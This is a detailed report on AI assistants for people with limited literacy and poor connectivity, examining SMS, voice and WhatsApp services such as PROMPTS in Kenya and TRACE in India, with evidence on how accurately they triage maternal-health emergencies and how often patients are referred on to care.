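# Designing AI assistants for people with limited literacy and unreliable connections

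## Who the users are and what ordinary assistants assume

An AI assistant is any AI system that answers people in conversation, by text message, chat app, phone call or mobile app. Health programs, farm-advice projects and researchers in Kenya, India, Nigeria, Zanzibar and elsewhere have built assistants for people who have unreliable connections and read with difficulty or not at all. Many of these services deal with pregnancy and newborn care, where late or wrong advice can kill. Ordinary assistants suit someone who reads well, has a phone to herself and stays connected until the answer is complete. For everyone else, designers have to rethink when an assistant should send a case to a human, how it should admit that it is unsure, and how many questions it should ask before it answers.

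Suppose a woman who is eight months pregnant has had a bad headache since the morning. She cannot read, so she borrows her sister-in-law's basic phone, which has number keys and no internet, and calls a health line where an assistant answers in her language. When she describes the headache, the assistant replies that headaches are common in pregnancy and usually pass with rest and water. Then the call drops. The assistant would have gone on to ask whether her sight was blurred, explain that a headache alone does not show whether she is in danger, and tell her to go to a clinic the same day if it was blurred, because the two symptoms together can mean dangerously high blood pressure.

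If she could read and had her own smartphone, she could have recovered most of this. The full reply would have arrived when the connection came back and stayed on the screen. On the borrowed phone she has nothing to scroll back to, and if the service rings the number again, the sister-in-law may answer. Her call was a broken session, a conversation that stops early because the call, connection, battery or credit gave out. The handset was a shared phone, one that several people use, so others may read, hear or answer messages.

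In maternal health, a severe headache with blurred vision is a danger sign, meaning a symptom that calls for prompt in-person care. Sending the woman to a clinic would have been an escalation, which means either passing a case to a human or telling the user to seek care in person. The remark that a headache alone is not conclusive was an uncertainty disclosure, a statement that an answer is unsure, incomplete or unavailable. Such disclosures help users follow an assistant's correct advice and resist its incorrect advice, which is called calibrated trust. A caller who cannot read has fewer ways to check an answer against a second source, so she depends more on the assistant's warnings.

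An assistant can miss an emergency by failing to escalate a case that needed it, or over-escalate by treating a case as an emergency when it is not one. Over-escalation can send a healthy woman on a costly journey or fill a nurse's queue. An assistant can also deflect, replying "see a doctor" when it could safely have given guidance. Evaluators measure missed emergencies with recall, the share of true emergencies that the assistant flags, and over-escalation with precision, the share of flagged cases that are true emergencies. If a service receives 1,000 messages, including 20 true emergencies, and flags 50 messages, 16 of them correctly, its recall is 80 percent (16 of 20) and its precision is 32 percent (16 of 50). It has missed four emergencies and raised 34 false alarms. Flagging more messages usually raises recall and lowers precision.

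### How many people read and connect

About 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women, according to *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, a page from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA). UNESCO still used that total in September 2026 but put the women's share at 63 percent, the Turkish news channel Haber reported in *UNESCO 60. yılda açıkladı* (2026). Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) explains that the official literacy rate counts people aged 15 and over who can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life. Someone who meets this low standard may still be unable to use written health instructions, so a text-based assistant would probably fail well over 739 million people.

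The UN's agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 2 billion people are offline in 2026, while 6.3 billion, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet. (The agency first put the offline total for 2025 at 2.2 billion and has since revised it to 2.1 billion.) Lack of coverage explains little of the gap, because about 97 percent of people live within range of at least a 3G network. At least 21 percent of the world's population therefore has coverage but does not go online. Price is one reason. In the least developed countries, the median data-only mobile plan costs 6.1 percent of national income per head, about three times the usual affordability target.

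In low-income countries, 32 percent of people use the internet and 57 percent of those aged 10 and over own a mobile phone. The rest of that age group borrow one or go without. People who count as online can also have intermittent connectivity, meaning a connection that comes and goes, is slow, or is switched off to save money. A mobile broadband subscription in a low-income country carries an average of 3.4 gigabytes of traffic a month, compared with 20 in a high-income country.

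### What people could and could not do with a phone

Research on phone interfaces for people who cannot read is much older than today's chatbots. *Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users* (Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with 90 people in India, Kenya, the Philippines and South Africa. Most were domestic workers or day laborers. None had gone beyond the eighth grade or used a computer, and 40 did not use a mobile phone. The 11 Kenyan interviews came from an earlier study. In the other 79, the researchers asked people to call a friend, write a text message and move money through a mobile banking service.

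Everyone could use the number keys and the buttons that start and end a call. Almost everyone could pick out the numbers in a bank's text receipt, even when the surrounding words were in English. At first, 56 of the 90 could not navigate a menu with submenus, even to return a missed call, so people dialed the whole number instead. Forty-eight of them did not understand scroll bars or realize that there was more below the edge of the screen. Among the 50 phone users, 24 could not type a single word.

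Of the 34 people who could do the tasks on their own handset, 23 failed when the researchers handed them a different model, apparently because they had memorized a sequence of key presses. People who borrow phones may have the same problem. Literacy was not the only factor in phone use, though. In the Philippines, where a one-minute call cost about seven times as much as a text, some young people with little schooling sent as many as 100 texts a day.

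Medhi and colleagues did not separate the effects of low literacy from those of inexperience with technology, since the people they studied had both. A designer has to separate them because the remedies differ. Limited literacy means being unable to read or write the language the service uses, or doing so only with difficulty. Speech and pictures help with this, but they do much less for low health literacy, which is trouble finding, understanding or acting on health information. People who read well can have low health literacy too. To help with it, the assistant needs to use everyday words and explain why a symptom matters. Translation does neither. Medhi and colleagues found that "jaundice" did not translate well into Hindi, and that some people recognized the English word more easily.

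Low numeracy, or difficulty working with quantities, is a separate problem. A person who dials phone numbers without trouble may still misjudge a dose or a due date, so "one tablet in the morning and one at night" is safer than a daily total in milligrams. People unfamiliar with phones mostly need help from another person. Medhi and colleagues recommended building human helpers into a service to show newcomers what it is for and how it works. Lack of practice may not be the only obstacle. Medhi Thies (2014), in *User Interface Design for Low-literate and Novice Users*, reviewed later studies that linked non-literacy to difficulty with hierarchies of information and with applying what a training video had taught. If non-literate users have these difficulties, reading a menu aloud will not fully solve the problem.

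The 2011 team tested how much speech and pictures help by asking 58 adults from poor districts of Bangalore to send 400 rupees to a sibling by mobile banking. Each person tried one version of the service.

| Version | Finished | Average time | Average prompts from the experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text menus | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Spoken conversation | 13 of 18 | 5.2 minutes | 4 |
| Drawings with recorded instructions | 20 of 20 | 13 minutes | 14 |

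The times and prompts cover only the people who finished. In the spoken version, a hidden experimenter listened and chose the recorded replies, so speech recognition could not fail, unlike in a real service. Five people still gave up or got lost. Some did not know the banking terms, and others mistook the recording for a live person and kept answering "Yes Sir". All seven people who had used an automated voice line before succeeded, compared with six of the eleven who had not. The group using the drawings also had an advantage, because they watched an introductory video while the others got a spoken explanation.

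In a second experiment, 13 hospital staff and community health workers, all literate, reported a tuberculosis patient's symptoms by electronic form, by coded text message or by phone to a human operator. Community health workers are local people with short training who provide basic care (in India most are called ASHAs). The error rate was 4.2 percent of entries with forms and 4.5 percent with text messages, but 0.45 percent with the operator, who repeated answers back for confirmation. Of the 26 errors in the trial, 12 could have harmed a patient, for example a severe cough entered as a mild one. A trained reader could have spotted only one of those 12 from the submitted data. An assistant that decides on escalation from a typed message could miss such errors too, which is a reason to have it ask the user to confirm.

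Language models have since replaced the hidden experimenter. In *First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces for Public Service*, Chaitra C R, Voora and colleagues (2025) asked 15 low-paid workers at an Indian university to look for a suitable welfare program. All 15 succeeded by voice, in 49 seconds on average, using an app from the researchers' own lab. Six could not use the government's form-based app because it lacked their language, Telugu, and only two of the other nine finished the form unaided. The study is small, several participants had ten or more years of schooling, and the timings leave out the network delays that users with poor connections face. When the connection weakened, the voice app switched to an offline synthetic voice without an Indian accent, which some people found hard to follow. Others could not tell whether the app was listening.

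### What each channel demands

Services reach these users through five main channels. Interactive voice response (IVR) is an automated phone line that plays recorded or synthetic speech and takes key presses or spoken answers. With a voice agent, the caller speaks freely and a language model composes the replies.

| Channel | What the user needs | What the user has to do | When the connection fails |
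|---|---|---|---|
| SMS | Any phone, some signal | Read and type short messages | The message waits and arrives later |
| IVR | Any phone, a call that holds | Remember the options, press a key or say a word | The call ends, and the caller usually starts again |
| Call to a voice agent | Any phone, a call that holds | Describe the problem aloud, follow a synthetic voice | The call ends, perhaps in mid-answer |
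| WhatsApp | Usually a smartphone, and data | Type, or record and play voice notes | Messages wait until data returns |
| Offline app | A capable smartphone, and someone to install the app | Tap, type or speak | Answers continue, but no human can be reached |

The two channels that work on any phone without reading both fail when the connection drops. SMS tolerates dropped connections but relies entirely on reading, and a single message holds only 160 Latin characters, or 70 in the script used for Hindi. WhatsApp voice notes avoid both problems for people who have a smartphone and can pay for data.

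### Why farm-advice services pair a phone line with a chat app

Five farm-advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar faced this trade-off between late 2023 and early 2025. They belonged to the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) Initiative, which the Gates Foundation funded and the German development agency GIZ ran. Human advisers are scarce in both countries, with about one public adviser for every 1,150 farmers in India and one for every 5,000 in Kenya (Pethe, 2026, *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*).

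*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the projects it covers most often chose a phone line for people with basic phones, plus WhatsApp or an app for people with smartphones. Younger and more practiced users took readily to chat apps they already had. The phone line was indispensable for reaching women farmers and older people, who more often lacked a smartphone or experience with chat apps. The two channels need different kinds of answers, because a phone reply has to be short and easy to follow by ear, while an app can show pictures and video. A project can use only one channel if it works through intermediaries, such as farm advisers or community health workers, who are more likely to have smartphones.

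Collis and colleagues trace one call through the system. A bean farmer in Kenya's Embu County asks in Swahili when she should plant. Speech recognition software transcribes her question, and a translation model translates it into English. Another component classifies it as a question about beans that depends on the weather, and fetches a forecast. A language model finds the relevant planting advice in a collection of farming documents and writes an answer. The translation model translates the answer into Swahili, and a speech synthesizer reads it to her five to eight seconds after she asked.

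The look-up step is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system looks up passages in a chosen set of documents, and a language model answers from them. Most of the projects used RAG, with dozens to more than 100 sources each. It gives the people who run the service some control over what the model draws on. The answers can still be unsafe, because the system can retrieve the wrong passage or the model can add something that the passage does not contain.

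Mistakes early in the chain are harder to catch because each later step works only from the text it receives. The projects found that transcription could turn a Hindi-speaking farmer's pronunciation of "mushroom" into the similar-sounding word for mosquitoes. The system would then translate the wrong word accurately, search for advice about mosquitoes, and give the caller a fluent answer to a question she hadn't asked. Such errors occurred even in well-supported languages. For smaller languages, such as Gikuyu in Kenya and Bhojpuri in Bihar, the speech and translation tools were often too weak to offer a service at all.

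Delay was the other persistent problem, and all the projects struggled to keep spoken replies consistently under five seconds. One project cut its average delay by a factor of 25, to just under ten seconds, which implies that replies initially took about four minutes. Its measures included hosting models in the country and sending smaller audio files. On a poor line, a caller who hears nothing for ten seconds cannot tell whether the system is working or the call has dropped. Newer models that take in and produce speech directly could merge several steps, and the projects had begun to test this.

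A survey of more than 800 users found that they were well satisfied, with an average net promoter score (the share of users who would strongly recommend a service minus the share who are critical of it) of 60, compared with 46 for digital farm services worldwide. But 30 percent had a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification, so the score is weak evidence about farmers who cannot read. A third of respondents said the information was not easy to understand, and people with less schooling were more likely to say so.

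Half of the farmers who had not acted on the advice blamed a lack of money or supplies. Pethe describes a Kenyan farmer who speaks to a chat app in her own language and learns that fall armyworm, a crop pest, is eating her maize. The app recommends a chemical spray that she cannot afford. Similarly, a pregnant woman whom an assistant advises to go to a clinic may not have money for the fare.

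## Escalation by text message: the PROMPTS service in Kenya

Advice to go to a hospital helps a woman only if she can get there and be treated. If the assistant passes her case to a nurse instead, a nurse has to be free to answer. PROMPTS, a free SMS service for pregnant women and new mothers, has years of evidence on both points. The nonprofit Jacaranda Health started it in Kenya and runs it with public clinics. By Jacaranda's count, it had reached 4.4 million mothers in Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania by November 20, 2026 (Williams, *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*, 2026).

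PROMPTS began in 2017 as text messages from Jacaranda encouraging women to come back for antenatal checkups, and the women texted back with questions. In NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), technology director Jay Patel recalls fewer than 100 questions a day when he joined, compared with 15,000 now. At first, staff answered them in the order they arrived. At today's volume, a woman who is bleeding could wait behind hundreds of questions about diet, so Jacaranda uses AI to sort the questions and answer many of them.

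### The path of a message

A woman usually joins at her first antenatal visit. She gives her phone number, due date and preferred language, and confirms her consent by text. She then receives 10 to 40 messages a month during pregnancy, then about 10 a month until the baby's first birthday. The messages include appointment reminders and lists of danger signs. She can text a question at any time.

A classifier predicts the topic and priority of each question, and a ticketing system queues it accordingly, as Jacaranda Health's *Triaging High Volume Code Mixed Maternal Healthcare Queries in Low Resource Settings* (2023) explains. The system now flags about 7 percent of messages as potentially urgent, according to NPR. These skip the automatic reply and go to a separate queue, where a nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and phone her. A model based on Gemma, Google's family of open models,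 answers common questions automatically, according to MIT Solve's competition profile, *PROMPTS*. Questions the model cannot answer with confidence also go to the helpdesk.

In Kenya the service handles English, Swahili and Sheng (a Nairobi mix of the two), and Jacaranda has built versions for Twi and Hausa speakers. *Scaling up health-care access for pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence*, from the Canadian research funder IDRC, gives a higher count for Kenya of English plus seven African languages.

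Published figures differ on how much the AI does alone. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the helpdesk automated roughly 86 percent of its replies around 2021 and 2022. Yet *PROMPTS* (2024), a case study from the vaccine alliance Gavi, describes staff reviewing every suggested reply before it was sent, so a person may have checked some of the "automated" answers. By about 2025 the AI was answering some 70 percent of questions by itself and about a dozen nurses were answering the rest, according to *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, a story from The Rockefeller Foundation, one of the service's funders. The 7 percent figure for 2026 counts only urgent messages, so the AI does not necessarily answer the other 93 percent alone.

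Eighteen nurses now cover the helpdesk around the clock, answering the messages that the AI escalates. About 1,050 messages a day are urgent, or 7 percent of 15,000. If the 18 nurses handle all of them in three equal shifts, with no days off, each nurse on duty gets an urgent message about every eight minutes, on top of the questions that the model was unsure about. Vatsa and colleagues put the response time for high-priority cases at one minute. Medical Xpress' *New AI tool helps provide better care to pregnant women in Kenya* (2023) gives one hour as the time between a flagged message and the helpdesk's phone call. Neither figure shows how long women wait in the slowest cases, for example on a night when several are bleeding at once.

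Slow replies have caused problems before. In 2024 Jacaranda noticed that a small group of mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. Many were resending the same question because they were waiting for a reply, and the delays were on questions that the model had passed to humans. Jacaranda retrained the model to cover more topics, and response times fell. The drawback is that the model now answers questions that a person used to see.

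Software can also cause delays. In Ghana, the system's response time rose over one month from under 2 seconds to as much as 45 seconds, while the usual outage monitors detected no problem. About 5 percent of the 27,000 mothers enrolled there had no recorded pregnancy status, and the system kept retrying their records, which slowed replies for everyone.

The nurses' urgent queue protects only women whose messages the AI flags. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher, asked in the NPR story whether anyone would catch an urgent message that the system had treated as routine, and how quickly. Nurses do audit the answers, but an audit the next day is too late for a woman who is hemorrhaging. Patel has said the sorting is 90 to 93 percent accurate, but overall accuracy doesn't measure how many urgent messages the system misses. If 7 percent of messages are urgent, a system that flagged none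 would still be 93 percent accurate.

One of the service's success stories is that of Veronica Kavindu, in Makueni County, who had headaches, swollen legs and abdominal cramps in the last trimester of her second pregnancy. According to IDRC, PROMPTS advised her to drink more water, raise her legs and visit a health center if she started bleeding. Someone from PROMPTS later phoned to ask how she was. Dehydration and ordinary late-pregnancy swelling could plausibly explain her symptoms, but headaches with swelling can also be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The advice in IDRC's account does not include a blood pressure check.

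A woman can also report serious symptoms in separate texts. Around 2025, Patel said his team was still working on linking a woman's second question to her first. Without that link, a text about a headache and a later one about blurred vision could each look less alarming than the two together.

### TRIM-AI, an earlier model for ranking messages

Jacaranda has used AI to rank messages since 2018. Its first system translated everything into English with Google Translate, which was poorly suited to texts that switch between Swahili and English mid-sentence. In June 2022, Jacaranda put a replacement, TRIM-AI, into service, which Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe in *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*.

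The team, from Pennsylvania State University and Jacaranda, started with a language model already trained on text in 100 languages. They trained it further on 939,819 unlabeled PROMPTS messages so it would learn how these women write. Helpdesk staff had labeled another set of 107,714 messages, each with one of 58 topics, such as back pain. The team used most of this set to train the model to sort messages by topic and kept a fifth for testing.

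For each new message, TRIM-AI estimated the probability of every topic. It multiplied each probability by the risk score that experts had given the topic, then added the results to set the message's place in the queue. Suppose bleeding has a risk score of 10 and diet a score of 1. A garbled text that is 20 percent likely to be about bleeding and 80 percent likely to be about diet gets 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. It would rank below a text that is certainly about a moderate problem with a score of 4, although many nurses would want to check the possible bleeding first.

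TRIM-AI reached an F1 score of 0.774 on the test messages. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and here it measures how well the model sorted messages into 58 topics, not the share of emergencies it caught. In a preliminary field test, TRIM-AI was about 17 percent more accurate than the existing system at predicting high-risk conditions. It also reduced the helpdesk's workload by about 12 percent, though human agents still answered the questions.

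By mid-2023 Jacaranda had a newer model that first assigned a broad topic and then a narrower one, with 176 topics in all. The first step had an F1 score of 0.85. Unclear messages mostly ended up in catch-all topics such as "pregnancy_general", which reveal little about urgency.

### Why SMS, and whom it leaves out

Rajasekharan, of Jacaranda, wrote in *How AI helps mothers in Kenya get the care they need, faster* (2019) that the typical user Jacaranda had in mind was a rural mother with a primary education and a simple phone. SMS works on her phone and PROMPTS is free for her, but with so little schooling she may struggle with the messages. At the time of the trial, PROMPTS had no audio for women who could not read or see well.

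Text also limits what an answer can contain. One PROMPTS message lists danger signs in pregnancy, such as vaginal bleeding and severe abdominal pain, and tells the woman to go to the nearest hospital if she has any of them. Even shortened, it is about 250 characters long, too many for a single SMS. Explaining why a symptom matters would take more messages, which a slow reader would have to piece together.

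For *Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool*, Ochieng’, Hariharan and colleagues (2024) surveyed 738 pregnant women and mothers of infants in two poor settlements in Nairobi, 45 percent of whom had enrolled in PROMPTS. The odds of enrolling were 1.84 times as high for wealthier women as for poorer women, and 1.70 times as high for women with a college education as for those with only primary schooling. Of the women who enrolled, 87 percent sent at least one message. The researchers did the survey by phone and missed women they could not reach that way, so true enrollment was probably lower. Some women without phones hear the advice from enrolled friends and neighbors, but they cannot easily report their own symptoms.

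Jacaranda has planned a toll-free phone line in Swahili for women who cannot read, but its status is unclear. The MIT Solve profile mentions a pilot of "voice-based features" for women with low literacy, but includes no results and no mention of a toll-free line. For now, women who cannot read have no proven way to ask PROMPTS a question unless someone reads and types for them.

### What the trial found

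Vatsa and colleagues, a team that included Jacaranda staff, tested PROMPTS in 40 health facilities across eight Kenyan counties. They recruited 6,139 pregnant women who came for antenatal care in late 2021. At half the facilities, chosen at random, research staff invited the women to join PROMPTS. Women at the other facilities received no invitation but could still join on their own. In a survey late in pregnancy, 85 percent of women from the facilities with invitations reported receiving pregnancy messages, compared with 9 percent from the others. The final interviews took place seven to eight weeks after birth and ended in August 2022.

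The researchers combined the women's answers into an index for each of six domains. For each index, the table shows the difference between the two groups, in standard deviations, and one of its component measures.

| Domain | Difference in index | One of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.08 | Correct answers on danger signs in pregnancy: up 3.6 points from 67% |
| Birth preparedness | 0.08 | Preparations made for the birth: up 0.13 from an average of 1.33 |
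| Routine care | 0.07 | Women with the recommended postnatal visits: up 7.4 points from 41% |
| Care for danger signs | 0.04, not significant | Mothers who sought care for a danger sign after birth: up 2.1 points from 14% |
| Newborn care | 0.09 | Babies always put to sleep on their backs: up 1.9 points from 3% |
| Content of postpartum care | 0.06 | Mothers who had a physical exam: up about 6 points from 54% |

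These effects are small. A gain of 0.08 standard deviations would move an average woman from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. But the effects are averages over everyone invited, including the 15 percent who reported no messages, and the service cost only 74 cents per woman at the time.

Care for danger signs, the domain closest to escalation, is the only one without a statistically significant gain. Its confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.08, so the effect could be zero or about as large as in the other domains. Care for mothers' danger signs after birth rose, but there was no clear change for danger signs in newborns or in pregnancy, even though women learned more about the pregnancy signs. One reason for the pregnancy result may be that more than half of the comparison group already sought care for at least one danger sign in pregnancy.

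The trial tested the service as a whole, so its results don't separate the effect of the helpdesk from that of the scheduled messages and reminders. They also don't show whether AI triage or AI answers made women safer, because the trial took place mostly before language models wrote replies, and TRIM-AI came into use only in the last months of the surveys. Women reported their own outcomes, and the trial was too small to detect an effect on deaths.

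Gavi makes a more dramatic claim, that women who received danger-sign messages were "3.51 times more likely" to seek treatment when they had such a sign after birth. *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior* (Jones, Kimenju and colleagues, 2020) reports this number from a trial of an earlier text service. Among women with danger signs, 52 percent of those who got the messages sought treatment (30 women), compared with 28 percent of those who did not get them (9 women), so the first group was a little under twice as likely to seek treatment. The 3.51 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when an outcome is common, and with so few women the true odds ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 10. The team also reached only 57 percent of participants for the final survey, and they moved women who did not remember any messages into the comparison group,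 which weakens the randomization.

### From a referral to treatment

The assistant or a nurse issues a referral by telling a woman to go to a hospital. She completes it when a health worker there sees her. A service that counts only the referrals issued can look safe even when the women referred stay at home.

Jacaranda does try to find out whether women get treatment after PROMPTS advises them to go to a hospital. Veronicah Nyiva had a piercing headache, a fever and bleeding while she was caring for her newborn, two hours from the nearest hospital by public transport. Edna Chizi was nine months pregnant when her baby stopped moving. PROMPTS advised both women to go to a hospital, and nurses later phoned to make sure they had been treated, according to The Rockefeller Foundation. This call is perhaps the most useful part of the service to copy, because it gives staff another chance to help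 a woman who is still at home.

Medical Xpress reports that 85 percent of mothers in identified cases go to a hospital, and Gavi reports that 90 percent of flagged high-risk mothers get hospital care. The first figure comes from Jacaranda. Gavi attributes the second to a randomized trial, but it is not among the results Vatsa and colleagues report. Neither figure shows how many women would have gone without the advice, and both depend on how women who did not answer the phone were counted. Jacaranda also tracks a "referral success rate", but Williams gives no value for it. After each reply PROMPTS asks, "Have we answered your question?", but a woman who says yes may still have no way to reach a hospital.

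Travel was comparatively easy for the trial's participants, who lived an average of 24 minutes from the health facility and had all reached it at least once. Even so, 31 percent had no access to a motor vehicle to get to the hospital, and only 27 percent could easily find 2,000 shillings (a little under $20) if someone in the household needed treatment. Amref Health Africa's *From tears to testimony* (2025), a report from Kajiado, one of the trial's eight counties, describes much more remote villages, a day's journey from the nearest hospital. For a woman there, "go to the nearest hospital immediately" is not enough. She may need a nurse to arrange transport or find closer care, and a false alarm could take two days and use up the family's savings.

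PROMPTS tries to prepare women for this with messages advising them to save money for transport and choose a hospital before labor starts. In the trial, the share of women who arrived at a facility less than two hours before giving birth fell by 2.8 percentage points from 25 percent. This is the only direct evidence on whether women got there sooner, and it was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

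Women who reach a health facility may still not receive good care. Earlier studies that Vatsa and colleagues cite found that fewer than 60 percent of women in Kenya received a full examination or counseling on critical topics, and that visits in low- and middle-income countries often lasted less than five minutes. Almost a third of maternal deaths in Kenya are thought to involve delays in seeking care, according to NPR, so getting every woman to leave home on time would not address most of them. Jacaranda therefore also trains nurses in emergency care. It asks PROMPTS users about their visits and passes the answers to hospital managers. Many mothers report blood pressure checks, for example, but very few report breast exams.

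## Deciding which messages are emergencies: two WhatsApp services in India

The published accuracy figures for PROMPTS do not show how many urgent messages its AI treats as routine. The teams behind two WhatsApp services in India have measured this for their own systems, using test messages, and explained how those systems sort messages. The nonprofit Noora Health uses TRACE to pick out emergencies for its nurses to handle. MATRI, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built with partners in India's health sector, replies to women directly. A nurse should still read any emergency message that TRACE misses, though perhaps too late. If MATRI misses one, the woman gets ordinary health advice and may never learn that she needs a doctor.

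Noora Health trains families in district hospitals across nine Indian states, mostly to care for mothers and newborns. Families can send questions by WhatsApp after they go home, and Noora receives more than 50,000 medical questions each month. Its first triage system gave a language model a list of danger signs and asked it whether each message described an emergency. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) explains why Noora replaced that system. It raised too many false alarms, and staff could find the cause of a mistake only by reading the model's reasoning, one message at a time. Changing the model's instructions could also break something that had worked, so every change required a full retest. The clinicians themselves followed a decision tree that combined symptoms with the patient's circumstances, but nobody had written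 it down.

### How TRACE sorts a message

In TRACE, a language model identifies what the patient is reporting, and then fixed rules determine whether it is an emergency. The old system did both jobs at the same time.

People write in seven languages, usually in Roman letters. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) found that using Roman letters can lower a model's triage score by up to 24 points. The first step is therefore to translate each message into English, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

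The same model then extracts symptoms, using a vocabulary that Noora's clinicians wrote. The vocabulary links 745 ways of describing a problem to 184 standard symptoms. For example, "bleeding ho rahi hai" (a mix of English and Hindi) and "passing large clots" both map to "vaginal bleeding". The model also extracts any context in the message, such as the month of pregnancy or the baby's age.

Finally, ordinary software applies the 231 rules the clinicians wrote to the symptoms, the context and the patient's stored profile. For 141 of the rules, one symptom is enough. A seizure, for example, is always an emergency. The other 90 also require a second symptom or a particular context. During pregnancy, for example, burning urination is an emergency only if the woman also has a fever. Most rules apply to one group of patients, such as women with high-risk pregnancies or women who have just given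 birth.

Suppose a woman writes "bachcha move nahi kar raha", Hindi for "the baby is not moving". The model extracts the symptom "reduced fetal movement", and the due date in her profile gives her trimester. In the first trimester, the rule returns "not an emergency", because women start to feel movement at 18 to 20 weeks on average, according to *Maternal perception of fetal movements*. In the second or third trimester, the rule classifies the same message as an emergency. Reduced movement can begin two days to two weeks before doctors confirm that a baby has died, so a prompt visit may save the baby.

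The trimester is a rough dividing line. The second trimester starts at about 14 weeks, so TRACE would flag a woman who has felt no movement at 15 weeks, even though that is normal. A wrong due date could also hide a real emergency. If the date is missing and the message does not mention the stage of pregnancy, TRACE cannot get this information from the woman, though Noora's nurses can ask her. TRACE also sorts each message separately, so, like PROMPTS, it could miss danger signs spread across several texts.

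### What the rules changed

To test the system, two of Noora's clinicians labeled 769 real messages. When they disagreed, which happened on 17 percent of messages, the senior clinician's label counted as correct. Noora could not outsource the labeling because its agreements with the government forbid sharing patient data with commercial labeling companies. The team used 342 messages to refine the instructions to the model and kept 427, including 147 emergencies, for the final comparison. All the systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same English translations. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published recall and precision.

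| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Emergencies missed (of 147) | False alarms (of 280) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, with a list of danger signs | 0.565 | 0.654 | 0.606 | 64 | 44 |
| Language model given the new rules | 0.837 | 0.586 | 0.689 | 24 | 87 |
| TRACE | 0.810 | 0.620 | 0.702 | 28 | 73 |

Most of the improvement came from writing the rules down. A model that read the rules and made its own decision did about as well as TRACE, and the small differences could be due to chance. The old model had been filling gaps in its list with general medical knowledge, which did not always match Noora's protocol.

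The results in the table also don't fully fit the reason for replacing the old system. Noora had tuned it to catch as many emergencies as possible and found that it raised too many false alarms. On the test messages, however, it missed 44 percent of emergencies and raised fewer false alarms than TRACE.

TRACE caught 29 of the 32 emergencies among women with high-risk pregnancies, but only 41 of 54 among women in routine antenatal care. About half of its alarms about women who had recently given birth were false. The share of emergencies it caught ranged from 73 percent in Punjabi to 87 percent in Telugu, but the Punjabi messages included only 11 emergencies, so catching one more would have raised that figure by 9 points.

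### Tracing a mistake to its cause

If TRACE is no more accurate than a model given the rules, its advantage is that staff can see which step went wrong. Jagga and colleagues give four examples from the messages they used for tuning.

A pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167. The model correctly extracted "severe hypertension", but the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk, and she was in a general health program, so TRACE did not flag her. The fix was to extend the rule to every pregnancy. TRACE missed a second emergency, in a woman past her due date, because the vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy.

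One false alarm came from a woman five months pregnant who asked what to do if there was swelling on her baby's lungs. The model extracted "breathing difficulty", as if she herself were short of breath, an error the engineers had to fix. The other came from a woman who was still bleeding a month after a cesarean section. The model identified her symptom correctly, but the clinicians judged that the rule on prolonged bleeding was too broad.

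A model that applies the rules itself can also give reasons for its decision, but those reasons may not be its actual cause. In TRACE, a rule triggers each alarm, and a clinician can read and rewrite that rule. Noora decided against training a model on its labeled messages because the clinicians could not have inspected or edited what it had learned.

Clinicians added 48 rules in the first months of use without waiting for the engineers. The model doesn't need a major retest each time, because a new rule does not change how it extracts symptoms from messages. But a new rule can change how many messages TRACE flags. A rule for a common symptom could raise hundreds of false alarms a month, and narrowing the rule on bleeding could make TRACE miss a real hemorrhage. Rerunning the rules on old messages whose symptoms the model has already extracted would reveal such effects with very little work.

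TRACE costs 0.093 US cents per message, about one and a half times as much as the model given the rules. The difference is about $16 a month at 50,000 messages. The team considers the extra cost an obstacle to growth.

### TRACE in daily use

TRACE went into service in June 2026 and has since sorted 152,421 messages, flagging 28,535 of them (18.7 percent) as emergencies. Nurses judged 17.8 percent of the flagged messages (the over-escalation rate), or about 5,100, to be false alarms. By their count, precision is about 82 percent, well above the 62 percent in the test.

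Everyday messages are probably easier to sort than the test messages were. In the test, TRACE flagged 26 percent of the non-emergency messages. At that rate, it would flag at least 26 percent of all messages in daily use, even if none were emergencies, but it flags only 18.7 percent. The nurses may also be more lenient than the clinicians who labeled the test messages, or too busy to correct every false alarm. Noora is still setting up a check on the nurses' corrections.

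The evidence on missed emergencies is weaker. Nurses can report messages that TRACE should have flagged, and they have not reported more than before, but Jagga and colleagues give no number. Matching the old system would also be a modest result, since it missed so many emergencies in the test. If the test results had carried over to daily use, missed emergencies would have fallen by more than half. The count also leaves out emergencies that both TRACE and the nurse missed, because a nurse would not report one she had overlooked.

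A flag also helps only if a nurse is there to see it. At the current rate, TRACE flags about 310 messages a day. Stanford's *Strengthening Maternal and Infant Care through GenAI Mobile Messaging* describes a support team of 20 people handling around 10,000 messages a day in India, Bangladesh and Indonesia. An undated project page from Noora Health lists live support hours as 7 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. If those hours still apply, a woman who writes just after 9 p.m. on the night before the day off would wait 34 hours for a nurse, whether or not TRACE flags her message. TRACE sends nothing to patients, so she would not get a message from it in the meantime advising her to go to a hospital.

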